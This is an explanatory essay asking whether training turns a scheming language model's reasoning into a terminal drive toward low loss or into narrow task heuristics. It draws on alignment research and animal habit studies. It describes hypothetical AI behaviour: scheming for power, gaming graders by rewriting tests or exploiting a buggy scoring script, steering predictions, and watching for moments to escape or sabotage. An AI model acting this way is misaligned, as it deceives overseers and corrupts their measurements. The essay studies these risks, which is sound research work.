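# When training compresses instrumental reasoning, does a model come to care about its loss or learn cheaper task heuristics?

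## What it would mean for a predictor to care about its loss

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers train it by running it over enormous amounts of text, measuring how badly it predicts (the training loss), and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to lower that loss slightly. Because training pushes loss down, people in AI safety have asked whether a model could end up with low loss as a goal of its own, roughly as a student can end up caring about grades.

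The dispute starts from a hypothetical model that already has some aim, knows it is in training, and predicts well because it has worked out that low loss will help it achieve that aim. Training then shortens that reasoning. On one view, the result is a drive toward low loss for its own sake. On the other, it is a collection of narrow habits for tasks such as writing Python loops or closing quotation marks, with no goal about loss. Both models would write the same code today, but they might behave very differently if given an option that training never offered.

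### Loss and reward

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and has a vocabulary of four words. It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. That word is "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the right word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training loss is the average of these losses over many positions.

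Overstating confidence raises a model's average loss under this rule. Suppose the four words actually follow the phrase in the proportions 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 1.21. A model that puts 0.85 on "all" and 0.05 on each of the others has a lower loss whenever "all" comes up, but its average loss is 1.75.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, it uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, then nudges all the weights in those directions at once. In the example, the network computes raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 and converts them into the four probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the ideal one, which is 0.44 − 1 for "all", 0.33 − 0 for "the", and so on. If training could subtract these slopes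 directly from the scores, the probability of "all" would rise to about 0.64 and the loss would fall to 0.45. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, and in far smaller steps.

In this procedure, the network receives only text, not its loss. The training program uses the loss to alter the weights. A model can know about its loss only by reading about machine learning and applying what it read to its own case. This knowledge is called situational awareness, which means the model knows that it is a model, that it is in training, and how the training scores it. A model without situational awareness can reach a very low loss, but it cannot reason that low loss would be useful.

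Reinforcement learning usually comes later. In the sequence that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a model first learns to predict web text, then learns with the same loss to imitate good responses to instructions, and finally learns from people's preferences between pairs of responses, through reinforcement learning or a related method. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and the update makes such outputs more or less likely in similar situations. Loss compares the model's probabilities with a token already in the text, whereas reward is a score for something the model did. The model's actions can also change what it encounters next, as when an agent edits a file and then has to work with the edited version. In prediction training, the model's guess doesn't change what it sees next, because the training program supplies the true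 text for the next position, a practice called teacher forcing.

Most of the evidence on models that care about their scores concerns reward, which can be very close to loss. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had a 14-billion-parameter model reason in writing before predicting the next token of a mathematical text, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) used a finer reward: the log of the probability that the model gives the true token after thinking, minus the log of the probability that a slowly updated copy gives it without thinking. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.44 and the model gives it 0.80, the reward is ln(0.80/0.44), about 0.60. The paper proves that the expected reward for a thought equals the reduction in expected log loss that it brings relative to the copy. Under that method,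 a goal of high reward would be nearly the same as a goal of low loss. Findings about reward carry over only in part to ordinary pretraining, where the model writes no thoughts and takes no actions.

### The chain and what training could leave of it

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it believes that doing so will bring about something else. Someone who studies Danish to get a residence permit has an instrumental goal and would stop if the permit no longer required it, while someone who studies Danish because they love it would continue.

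Now take a model partway through predicting a line of code:

```
for i in range(len(prices)):
    total += prices[
```

The next token is almost certainly `i`. The hypothetical model gets there as follows:

1. It has a further goal, G. Say that it wants many copies of itself to be running in five years.
2. It believes that low loss serves G, because developers keep and deploy the models that predict well.
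3. It believes that a high probability on `i` gives low loss here.
4. It puts a high probability on `i`.

The belief in step 2 links G to loss, and the belief in step 3 links loss to the output. The knowledge that `i` belongs in the brackets comes from having seen many loops, and any model that predicts well needs that knowledge, whatever its goals. Steps 1 and 2 supply the motive, which adds only a reason to use the knowledge. That reason is the same at every token of every document, so these steps are obvious candidates for compression during training.

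Compression happens when training shortens or removes a computation while preserving its outputs on the training data. The later argument addresses why training would favour shorter computations. If training does favour them, compression could stop at three places.

Training could leave the model's instrumental reasoning intact. The model is then a schemer, which seeks a good training score to gain power that it can use for some later goal.

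Training could remove the reasoning that links G to low loss, so that the model aims at low loss for its own sake. The model would still work out at each position which output achieves it. This is a loss drive, a terminal goal that applies across contexts, whether the text is Python or a wedding speech.

Training could also cut both links, leaving a model that responds directly to the pattern. For example, inside a loop over `i`, it writes `i` after an opening bracket. This is a task heuristic, and it contains no representation of loss. A model that worked only this way would need a vast number of heuristics, and a collection of them that together scores well is a kludge.

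Cutting a link between G and a model's predictions does not delete G. The model could predict code using heuristics alone and still have its old goal elsewhere in the network, influencing other behaviour. So the heuristic outcome establishes what drives the predictions, but not what goals the model as a whole has.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) includes all three outcomes among the possibilities for what a pretrained language model is internally: a loose collection of heuristics, an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss (the same log loss), and a deceptive agent seeking power. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly divides the possibilities for reinforcement learning into schemers, kludges and "fitness-seekers". Fitness-seekers terminally want influence over the deployed system or something close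 upstream of that influence, such as reward.

Neither list is meant to be complete. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls the three families central but not exhaustive, and Hubinger and colleagues mostly work with a different hypothesis instead, that the model is a general predictive model of the world that infers what situation produced the text. Such a model has no goal about loss, but "narrow habit" describes it poorly. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that any account based on heuristics has to allow for mechanisms as complex as induction heads, which are circuits that researchers have found in real language models. A task heuristic therefore doesn't have to be a lookup table and can be fairly general, as long as its computation never uses a belief about the score.

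### Why training data cannot separate them

All three models put the same probability on `i`, so they have the same loss here and at every other position where their outputs agree. Because the training loss depends only on outputs, something else must explain why one kind of model is more likely to emerge than another, if it is. One possibility is how easily gradient descent reaches each kind from its starting point.

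*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known small example of this from reinforcement learning, in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. No training score could have revealed the difference, because both behaviours led the agent to the coin.

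To tell the outcomes apart, we need a situation where the links matter. Two such situations are enough for the line of code. In the first, the model learns that low loss no longer serves G, perhaps because the developers have already decided to retire the model. In the second, low loss still serves G, but the model learns that a bug in the scoring script counts `0` as the correct token at this position.

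| What training left | Low loss no longer serves G | The buggy script gives low loss to `0` |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | Stops bothering to predict well, unless something else now serves G | Puts its probability on `0` |
| A loss drive | Predicts as before | Puts its probability on `0` |
| A task heuristic | Predicts as before | Puts its probability on `i` |

The buggy script separates the heuristic from the other two, and the retirement notice singles out the schemer. Many real experiments resemble only the buggy script. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A schemer and a model that values reward terminally both fit this definition, and the paper states that it does not distinguish them. A high measurement is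 evidence that the link between score and output is intact, but it doesn't show whether the model seeks the score to serve a further goal.

The same paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on habits about what pleases users, but in coding tasks that resemble its training environments, it might reason explicitly about graders. The three outcomes could then coexist in one network.

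### A criterion for caring about the score

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a criterion based only on an agent's choices. An agent optimizes reward if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a coding agent might have to choose between rewriting the tests so that a broken program passes and fixing the program while the grader is offline and records nothing. An agent that cares about reward rewrites the tests, while one that cares about working software fixes the program. Turner's criterion does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly, so it can count a model as a reward optimizer where the 2026 definition would not.

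For a predictor, the task is to give the text its right probabilities, and pursuing low loss without doing the task means lowering the loss some other way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can predict its users better, or it can change who the users are, so that the remaining ones are easier to predict. A code model could do something similar in an editor that inserts its suggestion and lets the programmer type on from there. Unlike a model with only a habit of completing loops, a model that cares about its loss over the whole session has a reason to suggest boilerplate, because boilerplate leads to more boilerplate, which it can predict almost perfectly.

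In ordinary pretraining, a model's predictions cannot change the text that comes next, because that text already exists. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training consequence-blind and concludes that it gives a model no incentive to choose tokens that make later text easier to predict. But it also doesn't penalize a model that would steer the text if it could, since the model never gets the chance. The post adds that the assumption of consequence-blindness weakens once models train on text that models wrote.

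Krueger and colleagues built a toy problem in which a predictor can lower its later loss by influencing what it predicts. A learner forecasts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The honest forecast for each is zero, but a forecast above 0.5 for one number removes the variance of the other at the next step. Forecasting that high raises the expected squared error now by about 0.25 and lowers it at the next step by the full variance removed. Learners trained by plain gradient descent kept to honest forecasts. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, the rate of these high forecasts could become high itself. The loss function was the same in both cases, so the incentive was always present, but only the outer loop could act on it. This is evidence about learning algorithms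 and does not show what a finished language model aims at. It suggests that a predictor that steers what it predicts is less likely to come from plain next-token training than from a process that selects whole models by their results over time.

Steering, which means accepting a worse prediction now in exchange for easier text afterwards, is easy to confuse with thinking ahead. To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the noun. A commenter on *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* found that OpenAI's GPT-3 preferred "a" when the animal in the cage was going to be a tiger. The model was using a guess about later text to predict the present token, which is good prediction rather than steering. Another comment in the same discussion proposes testing for steering by finding tokens that are rare in the training data but lead into very predictable text,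 and checking whether the model produces them too often.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the correct probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and shows that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from the forecaster's belief. A predictor with a loss drive would therefore have reason to misreport whenever somebody acts on its predictions.

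Steering would be ambiguous evidence, because people often steer conversations and a language model may do so only because it is imitating a writer who would. One commenter on *testing for consequence blindness in llms using the hi ads* regards this as a central obstacle to running the 2020 test on language models. A reply suggests using material far from the training data, such as an invented language, where simple imitation should fail. The absence of steering would also be ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor that makes each individual output the best prediction it can and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier. A loss drive could be short-sighted in the same way and apply only to the current token. A model with such a drive would never steer, and the drive would look like a habit until the model encountered something like the buggy scoring script.

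## What long practice does to a means in people and animals

Psychologists argued over the same two outcomes long before language models existed. A person may do something for years to get something else, then keep doing it after they stop caring about that original goal. One explanation is that they now want the activity for its own sake. Another is that familiar surroundings trigger a routine, without the person wanting anything from it.

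### Functional autonomy

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, defended the first explanation. His best-known case is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker. His original motive is gone, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. Similarly, a miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding when he no longer needs the money, and a good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport argued that the adult motive grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it.

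The cases are easy to recognise, but they are weak evidence about how the change happened. The sailor's years at sea presumably brought him friends and adventure as well as wages, and he may always have loved the sea for the friends and adventure. Many people also do one job for decades without growing fond of it, and some enjoy sailing from their first afternoon.

Allport's experimental evidence has a different problem. It shows behaviour outlasting its cause, but none of it looks much like longing for the sea. Rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often went on performing it when full. Rats whose ears had been irritated by an experimenter were still cleaning them unusually often a month later, after the ears had healed. Molluscs that burrow with the tide kept up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory. Allport put acquired ends and leftover routines under one heading, but settling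 the dispute about loss requires distinguishing them.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few inborn instincts, objected to Allport's principle that practice turns means into ends. If it were true, the most practised skills should motivate people most, yet people walk, talk and dress for reasons outside those skills. Allport largely conceded this and revised the principle so that a skill motivates people only while it is still developing. A learner driver is eager to master the car, but once driving is automatic it serves other motives. Interests such as art or science keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes them.

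The revision matters here because it implies that, past a certain point, more practice makes an activity less of an end. Under it, a model trained to predict code would stop treating closing brackets as an end once it had mastered them, but predicting the next word of a novel could remain an end because the model could never perfect it. But the revised principle relies on the discomfort people feel about unfinished tasks, and gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to that.

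### The devaluation test

In the early 1980s two Cambridge psychologists found a way to ask whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, proceeded as follows:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. A common method is to pair eating the food with nausea from lithium chloride.
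3. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing. Had it delivered the food, they could have learned during the test that pressing brought something nasty.
4. The experimenters compared how much the two groups pressed.

Both groups of rats had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing in both. The rats that disliked the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than the other group. Pressing had never brought them food they already disliked, so they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad.

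Adams then varied the amount of practice in a 1982 experiment, which Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues summarise in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. Rats made either 100 or 500 presses, each earning a pellet, before the experimenters devalued the food. After 100 presses, an aversion to the pellets reduced pressing. After 500, rats with the aversion pressed as often as rats without it.

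*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, a 2013 study, found that overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food after it was devalued but visited the food tray less. The food had lost its appeal, so a lingering desire for it doesn't explain the pressing. When the lever began delivering the nauseating food again, rats that had received saline rather than a dopamine blocker also pressed less. A habit can be unaffected by what the animal knows about an outcome and still change when the outcome directly follows the response.

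The effect of overtraining is less reliable than textbook accounts suggest. Watson and colleagues report a 2021 experiment in which rats again earned a pellet for every press and were sensitive to devaluation after both two and ten sessions. In another experiment, rats were insensitive after two days and sensitive after twenty. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

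Other features of training often matter more than its length. Habits appear sooner when food depends on the time since the last reward than when it depends on the number of presses, probably because extra presses then bring so little extra food. Rats that learn two responses for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to the foods' value however long they train. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and rats were sensitive after one session but insensitive after six. Mice can press the same lever for the same food out of habit in one setting and because they want the food in another.

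### A planner and a cache

Why would a brain keep two ways of choosing the same action? In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, answered with a model in which a planner competes with a store of remembered values. The planner works out an action's value from its consequences:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

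Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, and T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The planner multiplies that probability by the value of the best action available in s′, and adds up the results for all the situations that might follow. For a trained rat, pressing always leads to food in the tray, going to the tray always leads to eating, and eating is worth 1, so pressing is also worth 1. If the food becomes worthless, the planner sets the value of eating to 0 and calculates that pressing is worth 0 too.

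The cache stores only the number 1 next to "press", with no record of why. The rat learns that number gradually. After each step, the stored value of an action moves towards the stored value of the situation that came next, so the value of eating spreads back to the tray and then to the lever. Looking the number up takes little computation, but after devaluation it stays at 1 until the rat presses and gets the bad food.

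In the model, whichever system has the less uncertain estimate controls the action. Early in training that is the planner, because it can apply one new observation to every step at once. But the planner also makes small computational errors that accumulate with each step it looks ahead, and the cache does not. With enough practice, the cache takes control of pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while the planner still controls visits to the tray, which is one step away. With two levers and two foods, the rat has less experience with each, so the planner stays in control. The simulations reproduced all three patterns.

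*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) treats planning as slower but more accurate than habit, so the drawback of habit is more error. This trade-off is closer to the idea of speed pressure in training.

Lesion studies support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which the model links to the cache, stay sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining. Damaging or inactivating part of the frontal cortex in rats that already have the habit makes them sensitive again. This result is more relevant to compression because it shows that practice had shifted control away from the planner without erasing the information the planner uses.

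It is less certain that a habit consists of cached values. Watson and colleagues describe a rival theory in which habits come from repetition alone and never involve value.

### The difficulty of producing habits in people

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits in people by overtraining, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a shape on a screen warned of a shock to one wrist. Some had 2 trials with each shape and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's warning fell by 74% on average, against 2% for the other, and the longer training made no reliable difference. A second version used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per cue, with a similar result.

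The third experiment added time pressure. Participants earned coins by pressing keys, with 32 repetitions for some cues and 160 for others, until a pretend stock market crash made certain coins costly to collect. People were still no worse at holding back their key presses for the cues they had practiced more. The last two experiments failed to replicate a snack-based study, the only earlier one that had found an overtraining effect in people.

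People probably form habits but override them when they have time to think. Most drivers have at some point set off for a friend's house and found themselves on the road to work. Watson and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people learned which of four keys went with each of four symbols, some of them over 4,000 trials. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. The heavily trained group tended to press the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but they pressed the right one when they had longer.

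More recently, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game in daily life and did find that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, did not detect habits. Repetition alone seems to be a poor predictor of whether an action becomes a habit.

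### Telling a habit from an acquired end

Persistence after devaluation shows that an action no longer depends on its original purpose, but not that it has become a reflex. A rat that had come to enjoy pressing levers would also keep pressing, just as Allport's miser keeps saving when he has no use for the money. The test can't distinguish a habit, which doesn't respond to the change in the outcome's value, from an acquired end, which outlasts the purpose it once served.

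We can tell a new end from a habit by changing what the person must do to get the supposed end. A miser who wants wealth for its own sake will switch to gold when he learns that the government has cancelled all banknotes, while one who merely has a habit of putting notes in a jar will keep doing it. For the predictor, the retirement notice is like the miser growing rich, and the buggy scoring script is like the government cancelling the notes.

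An acquired end should also produce new behaviour. The banker who misses the sea can look up trains to the coast, which no habit from his sailing days would make him do. The closest evidence in animals comes from cues that have accompanied food. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, found that animals would learn to work for such a cue even after the food had lost its value. The response was new, so an old reflex cannot explain it. Daw and colleagues interpret a similar finding as evidence that the brain had cached the cue's value. So a cache can sustain something like an acquired end when it stores the value of something the animal can seek, rather than the value of one particular movement. These findings do not show whether such an end would last for decades, as the sailor's did.

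Persistence can also serve a purpose that the experimenter overlooked. In a study of cinema-goers, people who habitually ate popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. The usual reading is that the cinema triggered a habit. The psychologist Jan De Houwer suggested that they may have thought a film incomplete without popcorn. If a model learns that its developers will retire it and still predicts well, it could likewise have some other use for low loss.

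### Where the comparison with gradient descent fails

At the start of the rat experiments, the animal demonstrably presses for food. It has learned from experience that pressing brings pellets, which it can taste. A predictor never observes its loss, so it is only an assumption that the model likewise starts out aiming at low loss. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to the rat's case, but there too the reward can change the weights without the model observing it.

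This also undermines the inference that pretraining strongly favours habits because every token leads to the same kind of loss. Watson and colleagues suggest that habits form more easily when many responses lead to the same outcome, because it is then harder to learn what each one does. Their explanation applies only to a learner that experiences the outcomes.

Rats and language models also differ in what they gain by dropping a plan. Planning takes a rat time and introduces errors. An ordinary language model runs the same number of layers for every token, whether or not some of them carry out a plan, so dropping the plan doesn't make the token faster to produce. Any pressure towards shorter reasoning has to come from another source, such as competition for the network's limited capacity.

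The brain has partly separate systems for planning and habit, which is why interfering with one can bring back the other. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a single set of weights and has no built-in way to preserve the original reasoning once a shortcut works. Training might overwrite that reasoning or leave it intact but unused, and the animal experiments are little help in predicting which.

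## The argument of 2019 to 2023 that cutting a reasoning step leaves a drive toward loss

A language model doesn't act sooner when it stops planning, as a rat can, so anyone who expects training to shorten the model's reasoning has to explain what pressure would shorten it. Several AI safety researchers tried to do this between 2019 and 2023, mostly while asking whether training would produce schemers. They pointed out that some of a schemer's reasoning has nothing to do with the task. If training removed that reasoning and kept the rest, the model would be left with a drive to score well and no further reason for it.

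### The argument in steps

The parts come from different works. Put together and applied to a predictor, they make this argument:

1. A situationally aware model has a further goal, G.
2. It predicts well because it has worked out that low loss serves G.
3. Working this out takes computation and tells the model nothing about the text.
4. Training favours models that reach the same outputs with less computation.
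5. Training therefore shortens the model's reasoning.
6. It does so by removing the step from G to low loss, while keeping the step from low loss to the output.
7. The model now aims at low loss and has no further reason for doing so, which makes the aim a loss drive.

Step 6 is the crucial step. Someone could accept steps 1 to 5 and still expect a kludge, because a kludge needs even less reasoning. The reasoning about G is supposed to be easy to delete because it is the same at every token, but the belief that a high probability on the right token gives low loss is also the same at every token. The argument therefore needs a reason why training would delete one and keep the other.

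The best candidate explanation for why a drive toward loss would remain is that a single aim is compact. A model that aims at low loss and can work out how to get it needs one goal and one general method, whereas a collection of heuristics needs separate rules for brackets, rhymes, chess notation and everything else on the web. The argument therefore holds only if speed pressure is strong enough to remove the reasoning about G and pressure toward compactness is strong enough to keep separate rules from replacing the rest.

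### Running time and description length

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues discussed both pressures in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. A model with a drive toward loss would be an optimizer with loss as its objective, whereas a task heuristic is more like the bottle cap.

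Pressure for a short description favours optimizers. Listing every turn through one long maze can take more space than writing down a procedure that solves any maze. Varied data favours them too, which the paper shows with a toy model. Training can spend P bits of effort on choosing the model, and the model will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. If the model does x bits of search for itself each time, and building that ability costs training f(x), the total effort that goes into each situation is

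(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and tuning during training supplies another 97.5 bits. With 40 kinds, the best x is 20, and tuning supplies only 15 bits. Pretraining text is extremely varied, so this calculation gives some reason to expect a predictor to search internally, though it doesn't show what the predictor would search for. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that many models of the time would rely mostly on heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

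A penalty on running time has the opposite effect. According to the paper, it should make optimizers less likely, because training then does the searching in advance and stores the results as heuristics. If a model is an optimizer anyway, the penalty affects which objective it has. The paper gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. People don't need that reasoning because they evolved to feel pain when they stub a toe.

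Evolution selected for reproduction, but people came to want food, affection and freedom from pain for their own sake, and hardly anyone wants genetic fitness as such. By analogy, training would leave a predictor caring about something like well-formed sentences rather than its loss. The analogy is imperfect because the hypothetical predictor already reasons about loss. No early human avoided injury in order to spread their genes, so there was no desire for fitness that evolution could have kept.

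The paper comes closest to step 6 in its discussion of schemers, which it calls deceptively aligned. Such a model has to work out what the training objective is and look for good moments to defect. This leaves less of a fixed amount of computation for pursuing the objective, so a time penalty should favour a model that has adopted the objective as its own. But this comparison includes only optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues expected a time penalty to favour heuristics over optimizers in general. They also suspected that the saving might be small on complex tasks, and that gradient descent might have no clear path to it.

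An earlier forum post, *Open question*, applies the idea directly to prediction. It describes a circuit containing an agent that reasons at length about whether to predict well, and suggests that a smaller circuit could skip straight to "yes". The smaller circuit could also never decide to stop predicting well. However, the smallest circuit would predict well without containing a drive toward low loss. If the answer is always "yes", any gate that combines it with the prediction passes the prediction through unchanged, so the smallest circuit would omit both the gate and the "yes".

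### Why simplicity might protect the whole chain

By 2022 the debate had turned to speed versus simplicity. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compared three people who all follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus does so because he has God's own values, Martin Luther because he wants to find out what the Bible requires and do it, and Blaise Pascal only because he wants to stay out of hell. Pascal represents the scheming model, which could have any long-term goal, so training can pick a very simple one. A model that shares the values training rewards has to store all of them, while a schemer can work out what is wanted of it as it goes along.

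A preference for speed counts against Pascal, the schemer, because a model that wants gold coins has to reason from the coins to the usefulness of doing well in training before it can start on the task. Hubinger nevertheless expected the preference for simplicity to outweigh the preference for speed, so that the schemer would survive with its full chain of reasoning. Hubinger's evidence came from translation models, where the smallest network that could fit the training data did worst on new data. Hubinger took this to mean that a strong preference for little computation produces poor models, and that developers would move away from it. The inference is loose, because those experiments varied the size of the network, which isn't the same as the number of steps in its reasoning.

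Prediction was a partial exception, because Pascal's advantage depends on the rewarded goal being complicated, and predicting text is a simple goal. In their 2023 work on predictive models, Hubinger and colleagues argued that nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world. Once a model can do that, giving it the goal of minimizing its cross-entropy loss should be almost trivial, although it also needs some idea of what data it is predicting. This supports step 6, since a loss drive would add very little to the model.

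But the goal that takes little computation may not be about loss. Hubinger thought a model was unlikely to care about the literal reward signal, because the signal is usually hard to specify in terms of the model's environment and could mean either the output of a mathematical function or the contents of some transistors. A goal about the loss figure has the same problem. "Predict what comes next in this file" is easier to specify, and a model with that goal keeps its probability on `i` even when a bug in the scoring script rewards `0`.

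### Where speed pressure could come from

One source of pressure to cut reasoning steps is the model's fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence on a single token. Hubinger described this as more of a hard cap than a soft preference. If a model has 80 layers and needs 60 of them for some token, it gains nothing by getting down to 50. Predicting `i` probably comes nowhere near the limit, but predicting the answer to a hard sum with no written working might come close.

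When the model needs all its layers to predict the text, any step it uses on G is unavailable for that prediction. The prediction gets worse and the loss goes up, so training favors removing the step even though nobody set out to penalize thinking. Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming is discussed below, distinguishes this pressure from the possibility that gradient descent favors fast computations even when they don't improve the score. Limited depth supports only the pressure that works through the score.

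Developers can also penalize length directly when a model writes out its reasoning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each written token subtracts 0.001, a model that writes 200 tokens explaining why reward is useful loses 0.2 every time, and reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen attempts that leave the explanation out. Hubinger suggested that written reasoning could create similar pressure even without an explicit penalty, since it encourages the shortest chain that solves each problem. The model would then have no reason to scheme on easy problems, though scheming might survive on hard ones, which need long reasoning anyway.

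Length penalties act only on text, though, so a model could stop writing that reward is useful and still compute internally that it is. Hubinger raised a similar problem for oversight, since training a model to write out its thoughts doesn't ensure that the relevant ones appear in the text.

Ordinary pretraining has no written reasoning and no penalty for using more layers. Many developers penalize large weights, but Hubinger and colleagues in 2019 counted such penalties as pressure toward simplicity. The only remaining pressure to cut a reasoning step is competition for depth and capacity on difficult tokens. Step 4 is therefore weak in ordinary pretraining, where a drive toward loss, as opposed to reward, would have to arise.

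Step 1 is also less likely in pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that situational awareness does little to help a model predict text, at least compared with how much it helps in reinforcement learning. One commenter replied that it should help more as developers filter their data more strictly, because a model that understands the filtering can better predict which text remains. Hubinger agreed that such knowledge has some value in pretraining.

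### Ten steps out of ten thousand

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tried to put numbers on the saving. The report uses "reward" for whatever feedback signal training uses to compute its updates, so its arguments are meant to cover loss as well. Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer needs:

- It has to reason from its long-term goal to the usefulness of doing well in training.
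- It has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power, even though its developers may be setting traps.
- If it also works against its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, it has to do that and avoid getting caught.

The predictor's chain includes the reasoning from a long-term goal but not the checking for opportunities. Carlsmith thought the reasoning might be easy, since the model just has to notice that a good score protects its goal. Checking for opportunities seemed harder to him, and he compared it to choosing the moment for a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into attempting one. A model that spent too much thought on this checking would do worse at its task, and training would penalize it.

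Carlsmith's estimate of the computation that scheming uses covers only the decision to do well in training. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model doesn't start on the task until it has finished them, the decision uses about 10/10,000, or 0.1%, of the available computation.

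Against this, scheming saves the extra parameters (weights) needed to store a more complicated goal. Carlsmith assumed that a model with a trillion parameters could represent or point to a concept like honesty with at most a million of them, or 0.0001% of the total. Scheming uses a share of the model's computation that is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters it saves. Parameters and computation steps aren't interchangeable, so this doesn't prove which matters more. But Carlsmith thought it would be strange, without some reason, for such a small saving in parameters to outweigh the extra computation.

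This supports step 5 of the argument. Carlsmith compares a schemer with a model that directly pursues reward, or some other goal that earns full reward. The same arithmetic can count against a loss drive. Suppose our code model has dropped G but still spends five steps at each token working out that a high probability on `i` would give low loss. A model that just writes `i` saves those five steps, or 0.05% of the computation. If saving 0.1% is enough for training to remove the schemer's reasoning, saving 0.05% might be enough to remove the loss drive's reasoning. The estimate doesn't count the extra parameters that the kludge may need for its many rules.

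Carlsmith called the calculation "very initial and hazy" and gave several reasons why it might fail. Networks do many things in parallel, so one part of a layer can reason about G while another works out which variable belongs in the brackets. The reasoning about G delays the prediction only if the prediction depends on it. Otherwise, it uses some of the network's width, and the figure of ten sequential steps no longer applies.

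Memory could also reduce the computation needed, because a model that stores its conclusion doesn't have to repeat the reasoning on every input. An ordinary language model can do a little of this within a document, since its computation for later tokens can use results from earlier ones. It might work out at the start of a document that low loss serves G, then reuse that conclusion for the next thousand tokens. A memory that lasted across documents would avoid more repetition, but Carlsmith noted that storing the conclusion also takes space, so added complexity would offset some of the gain in speed.

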